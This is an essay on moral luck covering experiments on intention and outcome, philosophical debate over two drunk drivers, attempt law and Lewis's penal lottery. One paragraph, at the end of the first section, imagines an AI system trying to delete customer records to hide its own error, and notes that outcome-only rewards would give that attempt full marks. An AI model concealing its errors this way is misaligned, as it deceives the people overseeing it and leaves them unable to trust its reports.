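# Intentions, Outcomes and Luck in Moral Judgment

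## What people judge when they judge conduct

People judge conduct partly by the agent's mental history and partly by the outcome. The mental history is what the agent believed, wanted, intended and attended to up to the moment it acted. The outcome is what the act brought about. Intentions and outcomes usually match, since people tend to cause harm when they mean to and mostly avoid it when they mean well. Philosophers discuss cases where they don't match under the name of moral luck, and psychologists have run experiments on such cases since the 1930s. They now also arise in training AI systems, because developers grade the systems' behaviour and a grade can depend on the result alone.

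Crossing intention with outcome gives four cases, shown here with a boy and a ball:

| | Harm happens | No harm happens |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent means harm** | Intended harm: he throws the ball at his brother's face and hits him | Failed attempt: he throws it at his brother's face, and his brother ducks |
| **The agent means no harm** | Accidental harm: he throws it to a friend, and his brother runs into its path | Harmless act: he throws it to a friend, who catches it |

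Experimenters write stories that vary intention and outcome independently. In *Moral Judgments*, a review of the field, Malle (2021) reports a stable order in the results. Participants judge acts where harm is neither intended nor caused most mildly, then accidental harm, then failed attempts, and intended harm most severely. So they judge a boy who aims at his brother and misses more severely than a boy who hits his brother by accident. Outcomes still matter, because participants judge a throw that hurts someone more harshly than a throw with the same aim that doesn't. This difference in judgment between two agents who differ only in what their acts happened to cause is called an outcome effect.

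Accidental harms and failed attempts are the informative cases for learning how people weigh intentions against outcomes. When someone both intends and causes harm, or does neither, judging only by intentions would lead to the same verdict as judging only by outcomes.

### Belief, desire, intention and care

The phrase "means harm" covers two states of mind, the belief that an act will hurt someone and the desire that it will. In *Crime and punishment*, Cushman (2008) separates them with the example of a host who serves a guest a cake. If the host believes the cake is poisonous, he does something wrong by serving it, even if he has no wish to hurt anybody and perhaps only wants to offer a dessert. He does nothing wrong if he hopes the cake is poisonous but doesn't believe at all that it is. Many people would still think badly of him in the second case, but they would be judging him rather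 than his act of serving the cake.

Cushman cites a standard philosophical definition on which an outcome is intentional when the agent both foresaw and desired it. By this definition, neither host intends to poison the guest. Some philosophers add that the outcome must come about in the way the agent planned. Suppose a third host believes and hopes that his poisoned cake will kill the guest, but the guest chokes to death on a cherry stone in the cake before the poison can act. The host foresaw and wanted the guest's death, and his cake caused it, but not in the way he planned.

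Ordinary usage of "intentional" is messier than either definition. In *Mental states*, Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026) describe experiments by the philosopher Joshua Knobe in which people called a side effect intentional when it damaged the environment and unintentional when it helped. This is awkward for any theory in which people decide what the agent intended before making a moral judgment, since the moral judgment seems to influence what they decide about intention. Cushman avoided the problem by varying belief and desire separately in his stories and reserving the word "intentional" for cases with both.

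Negligence is the failure to take the care that a reasonable agent would have taken, so it concerns what the agent did not think about or check. A boy throwing a ball to his friend needs to take more care in a narrow yard with his brother running about than in an empty field. Shultz (1990), in *A Rule Based Model of Judging Harm-doing*, calls an agent who acts without due care reckless when harm is highly foreseeable and negligent when it is less foreseeable.

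Shultz calls harm accidental only if it involved no intention, recklessness or negligence. In the two-by-two experiments, the word covers any harm the agent neither foresaw nor wanted, so careful and careless agents fall in the same cell, even though people judge them differently. According to Malle, people ask whether the agent could have prevented the harm and whether he should have, and if they answer yes to both, they may blame him heavily for an accident. So if an experiment doesn't say how careful the agent was, participants have to guess, and a bad outcome may well influence their guess.

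### The question put to the judge

A participant's answer also depends on what the experimenter asks. Cushman asked separate groups about wrongness, permissibility, blame and punishment. The character question in the table comes from children's stories that Nobes, Panagiotaki and Bartholomew returned to in *The influence of intention, outcome and question-wording*.

| Judgment | Typical question | What it is about |
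|---|---|---|
| Permissibility | Was Jenny's behaviour permissible or forbidden? | An intentional act, often one not yet done |
| Wrongness | How wrong was Jenny's behaviour? | An intentional act already done |
| Blame | How much blame does Jenny deserve? | The person, for an act or for an unintended result |
| Punishment | How much should Jenny be punished? | What ought to happen to the person |
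| Character | Is Anne nasty or nice? | What the person is like in general |

Malle argues that these five questions are not interchangeable, based partly on how people talk. In a random sample of 100 uses of "morally wrong" from a large corpus of American English, only one referred to behaviour that was arguably unintentional. The phrase "how wrong was what" never occurred in the corpus, whereas it is natural to ask how much blame someone deserves for what happened. If wrongness attaches to acts and blame can also attach to results, blame should depend more on the outcome than wrongness does. Cushman did find that outcomes affect judgments of blame and punishment more than judgments of wrongness and permissibility.

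Permissibility and wrongness may also differ. Malle and his co-workers told participants about a runaway trolley that someone can switch onto another track, where it will kill one person instead of several. Of those asked whether switching was permissible, 65% said yes. In a comparable group, 49% called switching wrong, more than the roughly 35% expected if "wrong" meant "not permissible".

The evidence for these distinctions is mixed. Malle also cites experiments in which participants rated acts as about equally wrong, forbidden and blameworthy, and one in which differences in luck had a similar, modest effect on all three ratings. He suspects the method is responsible, because the experimenters asked about acts already done and used sliding scales, which may have led participants to treat the questions as interchangeable. His suspicion is reasonable, but he grants that nobody has yet done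 the full comparison that would test it.

Malle distinguishes punishment and character judgments from moral judgment proper. Punishment is a sanction based on a moral judgment, and people can make the judgment without wanting the sanction. In games played for money, players who could send the offender a note of disapproval took less money from him. Character judgments concern the sort of person who would do the act, and mental states can matter to them even when the act is unobjectionable. Kupfer and colleagues give the example of a chief executive who asks for a marble table engraved with his own likeness. Participants judged his character more harshly than that of an executive who asked for a cash bonus, though they judged neither request wrong.

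### Two research traditions

For decades, two groups of psychologists held incompatible views of adult moral judgment. One group followed Jean Piaget, who in 1932 published a study of how children judge stories. Margoni and Surian (2016), in *Explaining the U-Shaped Development of Intent-Based Moral Judgments*, describe a typical pair of stories in which a well-meaning child accidentally breaks fifteen cups and a child who is up to no good accidentally breaks one. Piaget asked which child was naughtier. Children of six or seven picked the one who had broken fifteen cups, and older children picked the one with the bad intention. Piaget concluded that children judge by results at first and later come to judge by intentions instead.

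Later researchers confirmed the shift with simpler tasks and found it earlier, at around four or five. They also found evidence that intentions do not simply replace outcomes as children's standard. Margoni and Surian review experiments in which eight-month-olds watched puppets try to help or hinder another puppet. The infants preferred a helper to a hinderer, but did not prefer a successful helper to one who had tried and failed. Margoni and Surian argue that children have a standard based on intentions from the start, but that preschoolers can't yet suppress the more vivid outcome when an adult asks them a direct question. This account relies heavily on which puppet a baby reaches for, and they acknowledge that they assume a rich interpretation of the infant studies. Still, acting the story out seems to help somewhat older children. In the live puppet shows of *Preschoolers Focus on Others'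 Intentions When Forming Sociomoral Judgments*, four-year-olds judged by intention even when the outcome conflicted with it, while three-year-olds did not distinguish between the puppets.

Another weakness of Piaget's stories is that they leave out how careful the child was. Listeners may think that a child who breaks fifteen cups should have looked where he was going. Nobes, Panagiotaki and Pawson (2009), in *The influence of negligence, intention, and outcome on children's moral judgments*, varied negligence separately in a study of 139 participants, who were children aged three to eight and adults. Intention had the most influence at every age, and participants also judged well-intentioned acts by negligence and outcome. As The Psychologist points out in its report of the work, earlier researchers had no measure of negligence, so a child who condemned carelessness would have seemed to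 be judging only the damage.

The other group worked in attribution theory, the branch of social psychology that studies how people explain behaviour and assign responsibility for it. Fritz Heider founded the field with a 1958 book. Attribution theorists mostly studied adults, and they thought people start from the harm and work back to a culprit. In Shultz's version, people ask four questions in order: did the accused cause the harm, is he responsible for it, is he to blame, and how much should he be punished? Each question presupposes the one before. Someone with a valid excuse ("I couldn't have known") is not responsible, while someone with a valid justification ("it was the only way to save her") is responsible but not to blame. If the accused did not cause the harm, the inquiry stops, whatever he may have wanted.

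Shultz turned these rules into a computer program and ran it on 95 English and American court cases. In one case, a negligent driver caused a collision, and a passer-by found a pistol in the car and handed it to an injured man, who was delirious and shot the passer-by. The program found causation and negligence but cleared the driver, because an event he could not have foreseen came between the crash and the shot. The court held the driver liable. The program's verdicts matched the final court decisions in 84% of the cases, and they matched 97% of the decisions in 58 simpler cases that anthropologists had recorded in societies without written law.

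Shultz then reversed the rules one at a time to see which mattered. In the court cases, reversing a rule about the accused's mental state hardly changed the rate of agreement, because when the program failed to find intention it could still find recklessness or negligence, and any of these was enough to rule out a pure accident. But the match with real verdicts does little to settle the dispute with Piaget's followers, because both collections consisted of cases in which someone did harm. They could hardly test what people think of someone who tries to hurt another person and hurts nobody, which is where the two traditions disagree. On the attribution account, an attempt that harms no one gives no ground for blame, whereas on the Piagetian account a mature judge condemns it for the intention alone.

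Cushman attributes the disagreement to the different questions the two groups asked. Attribution theorists usually asked how much blame or punishment somebody deserved, while Piaget's followers more often asked whether somebody had been bad, wrong or naughty. If outcomes affect judgments of blame more than judgments of wrongness, each group could have described its own data correctly and been wrong only in generalising to all moral judgment. Piagetian tasks often included questions about punishment too, so the choice of question probably explains only part of the disagreement.

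The wording of a question can affect the answers even within one kind of judgment. Nobes and colleagues re-examined two studies in which both children and adults had seemed to ignore intentions. In one story, Kevin wants to scare his friend Rob with a tarantula but gives him a puppy by mistake. In another, he wants to give Rob a puppy but hands him a tarantula. On a five-point scale where high numbers are good, adults in the original study gave the failed attempt 4.83 and the accident 1.75, the reverse of the usual order. But they had been asked whether it was okay for Kevin to give Rob a puppy, and giving someone a puppy is okay. Nobes and colleagues got the same result when they asked the original question. When they instead asked whether the child in the story was good, bad or just okay, four- and five-year-olds weighed intention and outcome about equally, and children from five or six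 onwards judged mainly by intention.

This fits Cushman's results better than it may seem to, although his wrongness question was also about behaviour. Participants asked "How wrong was Jenny's behaviour?" can count what Jenny was trying to do as part of her behaviour. The question "Is it okay to give Rob a puppy?" describes the act by what Rob received and leaves out the intention.

### When the judge sees only the result

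Nobes and colleagues also suggest that a child who says Kevin should get in trouble may be predicting what a parent, who can't read minds, would do on finding a frightened boy and a tarantula.

Developers who train an AI system can be in the parent's position. A reward is a number that a person or a program assigns to a system's behaviour, and training makes behaviour that earned high numbers more likely. A preference label is a judge's record of which of two pieces of behaviour is better. Developers use many such labels to train a model, often by first fitting a second model that predicts the judge's choices and supplies the reward. Both signals can reflect only what the judge sees. If the judge sees only the result, the table of four cases reduces to its two columns, because intended harm gets the same mark as accidental harm and a failed attempt gets the same mark as a harmless act. Suppose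 one system deletes a customer's records because a faulty index listed them as duplicates, and another tries to delete them to hide an error but lacks permission. A reward computed from the state of the records afterwards penalises the honest mistake and gives the attempted cover-up full marks.

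## Two drunk drivers: the philosophical problem of moral luck

Tom and Chris leave the same party equally drunk, and each starts driving home. Each loses control on the same bend at the same speed. Tom's car hits a tree, while Chris's hits a child, who dies. Many people feel that Chris has done something much worse than Tom and deserves more blame. Yet Tom took the same risk for the same reasons, and he was just lucky that nobody was standing in his way.

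Psychologists who measure outcome effects ask whether people judge two such drivers differently because of what happened, while philosophers ask whether the drivers actually differ morally. Resultant moral luck, if it exists, is a difference in the drivers' moral standing, such as how much blame they deserve, due to results outside their control. A strong outcome effect wouldn't prove that it exists, because the people judging the drivers could all be mistaken.

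### Four claims that can't all be true

The difficulty comes from a principle that sounds obvious when someone states it in general terms. Philosophers call it the control principle. It conflicts with the usual reaction to Chris as follows:

1. People are morally assessable only for what is within their control (the control principle).
2. If two people differ only in ways beyond their control, nobody should assess them differently (its corollary).
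3. Tom and Chris differ only in ways that were beyond their control.
4. Chris is more blameworthy than Tom.

Claim 2 follows from claim 1, and claims 2 and 3 together contradict claim 4. So anyone who wants to keep thinking that Chris is worse must either give up the control principle or find a difference between the drivers that isn't mentioned in the story.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Moral Luck* (2004, revised 2025) supports the control principle with everyday cases. If a woman steps on your toes, you stop blaming her once you learn that somebody pushed her. If two careful drivers are obeying every rule of the road and one of them kills a dog that runs out in front of the car, people are reluctant to think worse of that driver.

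Claim 3 needs careful reading because the death was, in one sense, within Chris's control. He could have avoided killing anyone by calling a taxi. But Tom could have called a taxi too. The only difference between them was whether a child was standing at the bend, which neither of them could control.

Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel set out the problem in a pair of 1976 papers. Williams coined the phrase "moral luck" and expected it to sound like an oxymoron, because many people think of morality as the one part of life that luck can't affect. Immanuel Kant had written that a good will which achieved nothing would still shine like a jewel.

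Nagel distinguished four kinds of luck, and the drivers illustrate resultant luck, which is luck in how things turn out. Circumstantial luck is luck in the situations a person faces. Nagel's example is people who collaborated with the Nazis in 1930s Germany but might have led exemplary lives if their employers had transferred them to Argentina in 1929. Constitutive luck is luck in what a person is like, such as having genes and an upbringing that make them a coward. Causal luck is luck in how earlier events determine what people do, which Nagel considered essentially the old problem of free will.

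Because of these further kinds of luck, judging people only by their intentions would not remove luck from moral judgment. Adam Smith held that all praise and blame belong ultimately to the intention, which would make Tom and Chris equally blameworthy. But suppose another guest, Dan, was just as drunk and meant to drive home, but his car had a flat battery. Eve would have got drunk and driven too if a cold hadn't kept her away from the party. If people can't take credit for what they don't control, Dan's flat battery and Eve's cold shouldn't count in their favour. The same goes for the cautious temperament of a guest who would never have thought of driving. Nagel concluded that the area of legitimate moral judgment seems to shrink "to an extensionless point", and he believed that in a sense the problem has no solution.

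### Gauguin and the lorry driver

Williams was more interested in how people look back on their own decisions. He imagined a version of the painter Paul Gauguin who leaves his family to paint in Tahiti without knowing whether he will ever be any good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Williams thought people would judge this Gauguin differently depending on whether he became a great painter. If so, his justification depends on how his painting turns out, and when he leaves, nobody, including Gauguin, can say whether he is justified.

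Many readers took Williams to mean that morality itself depends on luck. In a 1993 postscript, however, he accepted that morality, as Kant understood it, includes the control principle, and argued that there must then be some wider kind of value by which people also judge a life. On this view, morality is immune to luck but is not the supreme value. The argument's weak point is the example of the painter, because if his success did not in any sense justify leaving his family, the example does not show that anything competes with morality.

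Williams's lorry driver, who runs over a child through no fault of his own, has had more influence on the debate about blame. Williams pointed out that when people feel sorry for the driver, they assume he has a special relation to the death, which his lack of fault can't remove. Williams called the driver's own feeling agent-regret. It centres on the driver's thought that it would have been much better if he had acted otherwise, and it may include a willingness to compensate the family. A bystander can also regret the death, but can't feel agent-regret about it.

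Agent-regret differs from guilt in that a person can feel it without having done anything wrong, as the lorry driver does. Philosophers who deny resultant moral luck can therefore suggest that some of the strong feeling about Chris may be a response to his special relation to the death, and that people mistake this feeling for a judgment that he is more to blame than Tom.

### Denying that the result matters

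Philosophers who keep the control principle conclude that Tom and Chris are equally to blame, and must then explain why it seems otherwise. One explanation is that the outcome changes what other people know. Observers seldom know how determined a would-be murderer was, and success is some evidence that he was serious. Similarly, news of a fatal crash may suggest that Chris was drunker or driving faster than Tom. Norvin Richards and Judith Jarvis Thomson both argue along these lines. Thomson imagined two equally negligent drivers, Bert, who causes a death, and Carol, who doesn't. She considered whether she would still feel more indignation at Bert after hearing how luck entered both their histories, and wrote, "I do not find it in myself to do so."

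But the story already makes Tom and Chris equally drunk and equally fast. If Chris still seems worse to someone who fully accepts this, ignorance can't be the reason. Not everyone reacts as Thomson did. In *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* (2022), Kneer and Skoczeń report that the vast majority of people who compare two such drivers side by side judge them alike. Claim 4 therefore has less support in common opinion than philosophers had assumed. It could still be true, since a majority can be wrong about what someone deserves.

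A different explanation concerns what people may reasonably feel about Chris or demand of him. Richards argued that if a girl accidentally drops your baby, you ought to find it distressing to meet her, even if you know that no one could have held on. Susan Wolf made a related point about the agent. She described a nameless virtue of taking responsibility for one's actions and their consequences, even those one isn't responsible for. She compared it to generosity because it involves a willingness to give more than justice requires. On this view, Chris should offer the child's parents whatever help he can, and it would be a serious fault in him to tell them that Tom had been just as drunk. People could easily confuse the thought that Chris should take more upon himself with the thought that he is guiltier.

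Darren Domsky objected that Wolf leaves out part of what people think. They want Chris to blame himself more than Tom does, but they also judge that he is more to blame. Michael Moore argued that if Chris ought to blame himself more, there is no good reason to deny that he is more blameworthy. Moore's argument seems right against anyone who says that Chris should feel guiltier than Tom. It has less force against the comparison with generosity, because we can expect someone to give more than he owes without thinking that he owes more.

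Henning Jensen defended unequal treatment on practical grounds. He argued that everyone takes some risks, so blaming every risk-taker as much as those who kill would set a standard of care that nobody could live by. He thought those who cause harm should still face punishment or pay compensation, partly because this helps to restore their integrity. Jensen could therefore defend treating Chris more harshly than Tom while holding that they are equally culpable.

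David Enoch, who had argued against moral luck with Andrei Marmor in 2007, compared moral assessment with the assessment of rationality in a 2019 paper. Suppose a basketball coach has to decide who takes the last shot of a tied game. Whether her choice is rational depends on the players' chances as she could judge them, not on whether the ball goes in. Enoch argued that moral assessment can work in the same way. He added that people have reason to want this, because how well someone handled her situation predicts her future conduct better than the result does. By this test, neighbours should worry as much about Tom's future conduct as about Chris's.

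Enoch's argument faces two objections. Blame may have purposes other than prediction, and philosophers who describe its purpose differently have reached different conclusions about outcomes. Williams would also have rejected the comparison with the coach, because he thought the painter's success could make his choice rational. But the coach seems a better guide to the drivers' case than the painter, since Tom and Chris weren't pursuing a great project whose success might have excused the risk.

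### Responsible for more, but not more responsible

Michael Zimmerman thinks there is some truth in the feeling that Chris and Tom differ morally. He separates the scope of responsibility, meaning the things a person is responsible for, from its degree, meaning how responsible or blameworthy the person is. Chris is responsible for a child's death and Tom is not, so luck has given Chris's responsibility a wider scope. But Zimmerman applies the control principle only to degree, and he holds that the two are equally blameworthy.

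Normally, a burglar who also starts a fire has made a further bad choice, and so is more to blame than someone responsible for the burglary alone. Chris made no choice that Tom didn't make, so the comparison doesn't support the objection that scope must affect degree.

Matthew Talbert gave a separate argument in 2024 that how blameworthy someone is doesn't depend on outcomes. In one case, two assassins both shoot a victim when either shot alone would have killed him. In another, the victim is so hardy that it takes both assassins' bullets to kill him. Theories of causation differ on which assassins contributed more to the death. Yet it would be odd to change one's mind about how blameworthy the assassins are because one had accepted a new theory of causation. Talbert infers that the size of a person's causal contribution doesn't affect blameworthiness. Since an outcome could matter only through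 the agent's causal connection to it, he concludes that the outcome doesn't matter either. Other philosophers, including Carolina Sartorio, have used cases of this sort to argue that causal contribution does affect how responsible someone is, so Talbert's starting intuition is in dispute.

Zimmerman runs into more serious difficulty when he extends his reasoning to other kinds of luck, as he believes consistency requires. He imagines that George shoots Henry over some insults, while Georg doesn't shoot Henrik only because he is too timid, too thick-skinned, or too deaf to hear what Henrik said. If Georg would freely have fired but for a trait he didn't control, Zimmerman holds that he is responsible to the same degree as George, even though the scope of his responsibility is zero, because he made no plan and fired no shot. By this reasoning, Dan, whose car wouldn't start, and Eve, who was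 in bed with a cold, are as blameworthy as Chris.

Nathan Hanna replied with the case of Jimmy, who has promised his spouse to stop eating at the local McDonald's. Jimmy would give in if he drove past while it was open, so he avoids driving past it. If people are as blameworthy as they would have been in the tempting situation, then Jimmy is as blameworthy as if he had broken his promise, which is absurd. Zimmerman can answer that other things about Jimmy count in his favour, such as the trouble he takes to avoid temptation. That answer doesn't help with Hanna's other case. Jenny grew up in a peaceful, isolated utopia and never developed the traits that would make her resist tyranny, so she would collaborate if she lived under something like the Nazi regime. Hanna thinks she is less culpable than a real collaborator. Zimmerman has to say she is just as culpable, which most philosophers who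 deny resultant luck don't accept.

### Accepting that results count

Those who stop short of Zimmerman's position can be accused of inconsistency. They don't blame Jenny for what she would have done elsewhere, so they let her benefit from luck in her circumstances and character. To be consistent, the objection goes, they should also let Tom benefit from luck in his results. Hartman's *In Defense of Moral Luck* (2017) makes this charge and concludes that results, circumstances and character can all partly determine how blameworthy someone is.

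Hartman argues by analogy from three would-be murderers with the same plan. Sneezy sneezes and can't pull the trigger. Off-Target fires, but a bird intercepts the bullet. Bulls-Eye fires and kills. Hartman assumes that circumstantial moral luck exists, so that Sneezy is less blameworthy than Off-Target even though she would have fired if she hadn't sneezed. Chance alone also separates Off-Target from Bulls-Eye, and this similarity is some evidence that Off-Target is less blameworthy than Bulls-Eye.

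The argument needs a case in which circumstances clearly affect blame and which closely resembles the difference between hitting and missing. Dana Nelkin doubts that any case meets both conditions. Sneezy's case is close to Off-Target's, but someone who denies resultant luck can say that the two are equally blameworthy. Circumstances seem to matter much more for the collaborator and his counterpart in Argentina, but one of these men spent years doing terrible things and the other didn't. That is not much like the difference between hitting a target and missing it because of a passing bird.

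In *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance* (1989), Lewis suggests distinguishing luck in the temptations people meet from luck in the results of their actions. When two people would both give in to temptation and only one of them meets it, they end up different in how they are and how they act, but hitting or missing makes no such difference. Lewis holds that an action is over once the agent has done his part, so calling it a killing describes it by what it later caused. By this standard, Tom and Chris did the same thing, and Dan, whose car wouldn't start, did less.

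This line is principled, but the control principle can't justify it, because Dan had no control over his battery. Anyone who blames Dan less than Tom has replaced the control principle with another, roughly that people answer for what they are like and what they do. That may well be a better principle, but it needs its own defence and leaves hard questions about where an action begins and ends.

Moore accepts resultant luck for a different reason. He points out that people resent those who cause harm more than those who try and fail, and feel guiltier when they cause harm themselves. They also treat consequences as morally important when deciding what to do. He thinks the best explanation is that people who cause harm really are more blameworthy. Philosophers who deny this can answer with the explanations already given, such as agent-regret and the tendency to infer carelessness from a bad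 result.

Moore also tries to explain why the control principle seems so plausible. In ordinary speech, he says, luck means something far from normal. A gunman who hits his target on a calm day isn't lucky, although a sudden violent wind could have deflected the bullet and he had no control over the wind. Moore agrees that morality should be immune to freak events, but he denies that this protects people from blame for the normal results of what they do. Chris could hardly claim to be the victim of a freak event, since the danger to people on the road is the reason drunk driving is wrong. But on this account, a drunk driver who killed a child on a deserted road at four in the morning would seem to have a better excuse than Chris, and it is hard to see why he should.

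Michael Otsuka's alternative fits the cases better. He holds that people are blameworthy only if they had enough control to have been entirely blameless. Once they knowingly take a wrongful risk, how blameworthy they are can depend on the outcome. Chris could have been blameless by calling a taxi, so the death can make him more blameworthy. The lorry driver took no such risk, so he isn't blameworthy for the death.

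Otsuka still has to explain why the result should increase the blame. He appeals to the victim's point of view, arguing that if a reckless driver kills someone's dog, the owner may reasonably resent the driver more than an owner whose dog escaped could. A defender of the control principle can reply that the greater resentment is understandable but not justified, or can agree with Zimmerman that the driver is responsible for more things but not to a greater degree. Steven Sverdlik raised the general problem in 1988. Anyone who accepts resultant luck has to explain exactly how results change a person's moral standing, and it isn't obvious how to do that.

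On the question of blame alone, denying resultant luck looks like the simpler position. People who deny it can still accept that Chris killed a child, that he should do things for the parents that Tom doesn't have to do for anyone, and that he will rightly feel worse. Once they accept all this, it isn't clear what else greater blame would explain. It is still unresolved whether they can justify treating luck in circumstances differently.

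### Murder and attempted murder

A court may have reasons to sentence people differently even if they are equally to blame. Many American laws punish murder more severely than attempted murder. American civil law also treats a negligent person who causes harm differently from one who causes none. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart asked why a criminal "who may be equally dangerous and equally wicked" should be punished less because he happened to cause no harm.

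For a long time English law had no general offence of attempt. *§ 27.02 General Principles*, a chapter of a criminal-law treatise, dates the courts' recognition of it to 1784. Lumen Learning's *8.1 Attempt* describes a case from that year in which a court convicted a servant who had tried to burn down his master's house with a lighted candle. His offence was only a misdemeanour, as every attempt was under early common law, however serious the intended crime.

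Lewis examined the usual reasons for the difference in punishment, using two men called Dee and Dum. Each shoots at his enemy out of malice, meaning to kill. They try equally hard and expose their victims to equal risks, but Dee hits and Dum misses. Lewis could find no ordinary purpose of punishment that separates them. They are equally wicked, and the public has equal reason to want protection from both. Deterrence doesn't separate them either, because people who attempt murder make no separate choice about whether to succeed. (Whether punishing bad results can teach people to choose better is a different question, which psychologists have studied with dice games.)

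Some say that a lighter sentence for failure gives the criminal a reason not to try again. Lewis replied that the law could get this effect by punishing each attempt separately. Others say that success shows an attempt was wholehearted. Lewis agreed that wholehearted attempts deserve more punishment, but he thought success was poor evidence of them, since careful plans can fail and careless shots can hit. Even if old criminals turned out to be more wholehearted than young ones, and age were a better guide than success, he argued, it would still be unjust to give the old longer sentences. A third defence is that the public or the victim's family will be angry if the killer gets the same sentence as the man who missed. Lewis said this might make the lighter sentence prudent, but it does not show that it is just.

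The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985), adopted in 1962 as a model for state legislatures, largely abandons the practice. For most offences it grades an attempt at the same level as the completed crime. According to *§ 27.09 Model Penal Code*, another chapter of the treatise, the drafters wanted the law to reach people who had shown a propensity for dangerous crime. A person who shoots and misses has shown that propensity as clearly as one who hits.

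Some states have adopted the rule. Pennsylvania Statutes' *Grading of criminal attempt, solicitation and conspiracy* gives an attempt the same grade and degree as the most serious offence attempted, unless the law provides otherwise. Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Grading of criminal attempt* has a similar rule from 1972, but its commentary notes an exception for murder, which carried a special sentence while attempted murder was an ordinary class A felony. Hawaii's legislature therefore accepted the argument for most crimes but kept the old difference for murder, the crime in Lewis's example.

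The Code's rule on attempts wouldn't settle the drivers' case, because a criminal attempt requires an intention to commit the crime, and neither Tom nor Chris meant to hurt anybody. The law can punish both for drunk driving, but only Chris for causing a death.

### A lottery on the victim's life

Lewis rejected the usual reasons for punishing successful attempts more than failed ones, but he proposed a new one that he thought worked better. He called a punishment a penal lottery if it exposes the convicted person to a risk of harm. One real example was decimation, in which each soldier in a mutinous regiment faced a one-in-ten chance of execution.

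Suppose the law sentenced everyone who attempted murder to draw straws, whether or not the victim died. Those who drew a short straw would die and the others would go free. The proportion of short straws would match the risk the offender had imposed. Someone who had exposed his victim to an 80% risk of death would draw from eight short straws and two long ones, and someone who had created a 40% risk would draw from four short and six long.

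Lewis then changed this system one step at a time. First, an official draws the straws before the trial and keeps the result secret until sentencing. Next, the official announces the result at once. Then the winners get a short prison sentence instead of going free, so that everyone takes the trial seriously. After that, the official stages an exact re-enactment of the crime instead of drawing straws, and the criminal loses if the stand-in victim dies. Finally, the original crime takes the place of the re-enactment. The criminal is executed if the victim died and gets the short sentence if the victim lived, which is the existing practice. Lewis claimed that no step made the system more or less just, and therefore that existing practice is exactly as just as drawing straws.

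Suppose, to use invented figures, that the law gives 25 years for murder and 5 for attempted murder, and that Dee and Dum each have a 40% chance of killing when they fire. Each faces an expected sentence (the average of the two possible sentences, weighted by their chances) of 0.4 × 25 + 0.6 × 5 = 13 years. Dee kills and serves 25 years, while Dum doesn't and serves 5, but when they decided to shoot, both faced the same possible sentences with the same chances.

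The equality of the two expected sentences justifies less than it may seem to. Imagine an absurd law with the sentences reversed, so that a man who kills gets 5 years and a man who misses gets 25. Dee and Dum would again face equal expected sentences, this time of 17 years. Any rule that applied to both of them would pass this test, including one that decided their sentences by tossing a coin. The two laws differ when the risk changes:

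| Law | Expected sentence at a 40% risk | Expected sentence at an 80% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 25 years if the victim dies, 5 if not | 13 years | 21 years |
| 5 years if the victim dies, 25 if not | 17 years | 9 years |

A more dangerous attempt carries a heavier expected sentence under the first law and a lighter one under the reversed law. Lewis's argument for the existing practice therefore depends on matching the punishment to the risk as well as on treating equal offenders equally. A court could also match them without a lottery, by giving 13 years to everyone who created a 40% risk and 21 years to everyone who created an 80% risk. But it would have to work out how likely each shot was to kill, which Lewis thought close to impossible. With the lottery, nobody has to know the risk, because the chance of getting the heavier sentence is the same as the chance that the shot kills.

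The example answers one complaint, that the law treats Dee and Dum differently from the start. But it assumes that Dee is no guiltier than Dum and doesn't deserve to suffer more. A judge who tells Dee that he is getting 25 years because he did something worse than Dum is giving a reason that Lewis rejected. Nobody would think a man more wicked for drawing a short straw, but Lewis thought the practice invites this confusion because the victim's death is both the harm done by the crime and the way the criminal loses the lottery.

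The example also doesn't show that equal chances are enough for equal treatment. Lewis set out the dispute as an exchange between "Yes" and "No". No says that equally guilty people deserve to suffer equally, and that these two don't suffer equally. Yes answers that courts never equalise suffering, since they don't give a cheerful man a longer sentence than a morose one. Yes adds that people happily use lotteries to share out burdens they can't divide. Lewis thought that Yes was winning the argument but that truth and justice were "somehow on the side of 'No'". The comparison with lotteries is also weaker for prison sentences, which are easy to divide, than for executions, which aren't.

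Another objection to the case for the lottery, raised by a student in Pomona College's course notes *Philosophy of Law Fall 2019* (2019), is that Lewis shows at most that a lottery would be acceptable and gives no reason to want one. Lewis's remarks about matching risks partly supply a reason, but only if courts are as bad at estimating risk as he supposed. He concluded that the practice is probably unjust, and admitted that he didn't understand why.

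Applying the lottery to the drivers makes the unease stronger. Suppose one in a thousand drunken journeys like theirs kills someone, and the law adds ten years in prison when that happens. When Tom and Chris set off, the expected addition to each driver's sentence is less than four days. Only Chris kills someone, so Chris serves the ten extra years and Tom serves none of them.

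## The welding class: Cushman's experiments on wrongness, blame and punishment

Cushman began his 2008 paper with two drunk drivers much like Tom and Chris. In Massachusetts, the one who hit a tree could expect a $250 fine, while the one who hit a young girl faced between two and a half and fifteen years in prison. Cushman suspected that people judge how wrong the driving was by what the driver believed and wanted, but also consider the harm he caused when deciding how much punishment he deserves. He tested the idea with a set of short stories.

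### Eight versions of one story

In one of them, Jenny is taking a sculpture class and has to weld pieces of metal together with a partner. The story has three parts that vary:

- Desire: Jenny wants to burn her partner's hand, or she only wants to weld the metal.
- Belief: Jenny thinks the heat will travel down the metal and burn her partner, or she thinks the metal will weld without hurting anybody.
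- Consequence: the metal burns her partner's hand, or her partner happens to let go in time.

Combining these gives eight versions, some of them odd. In one, Jenny wants to burn her partner but doesn't think that welding will do it. In another, she expects the burn but doesn't want it. Cushman wrote all eight versions for each of eight settings, including a carnival and a dentist's office, which made 64 stories. Volunteers on a website each read eight stories, with a different setting and combination in each. For each question, 160 people gave ratings on a seven-point scale.

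Cushman then averaged the ratings for each story and analysed the 64 averages instead of the individual answers. He wanted to know whether a pattern held across stories about burned hands, broken ankles and poisonings, or only in the sculpture class. But averaging hides disagreement between participants, so his figures show what affects a story's typical rating, not how much people agree.

### What outcomes add

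Within each setting, the average ratings of the eight versions differ. Cushman calculated how much of this variability went with each factor:

| Judgment | Belief | Desire | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Permissibility | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| Blame | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| Punishment | 38% | 30% | 20% |

The remainder in each row comes from interactions between the factors and from error.

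Mental states matter most for punishment, as they do for wrongness. In the table, belief and desire together account for 68% of the variability in punishment, and the consequence accounts for 20%. Outcomes therefore have some influence on punishment, whereas they hardly affect judgments of wrongness.

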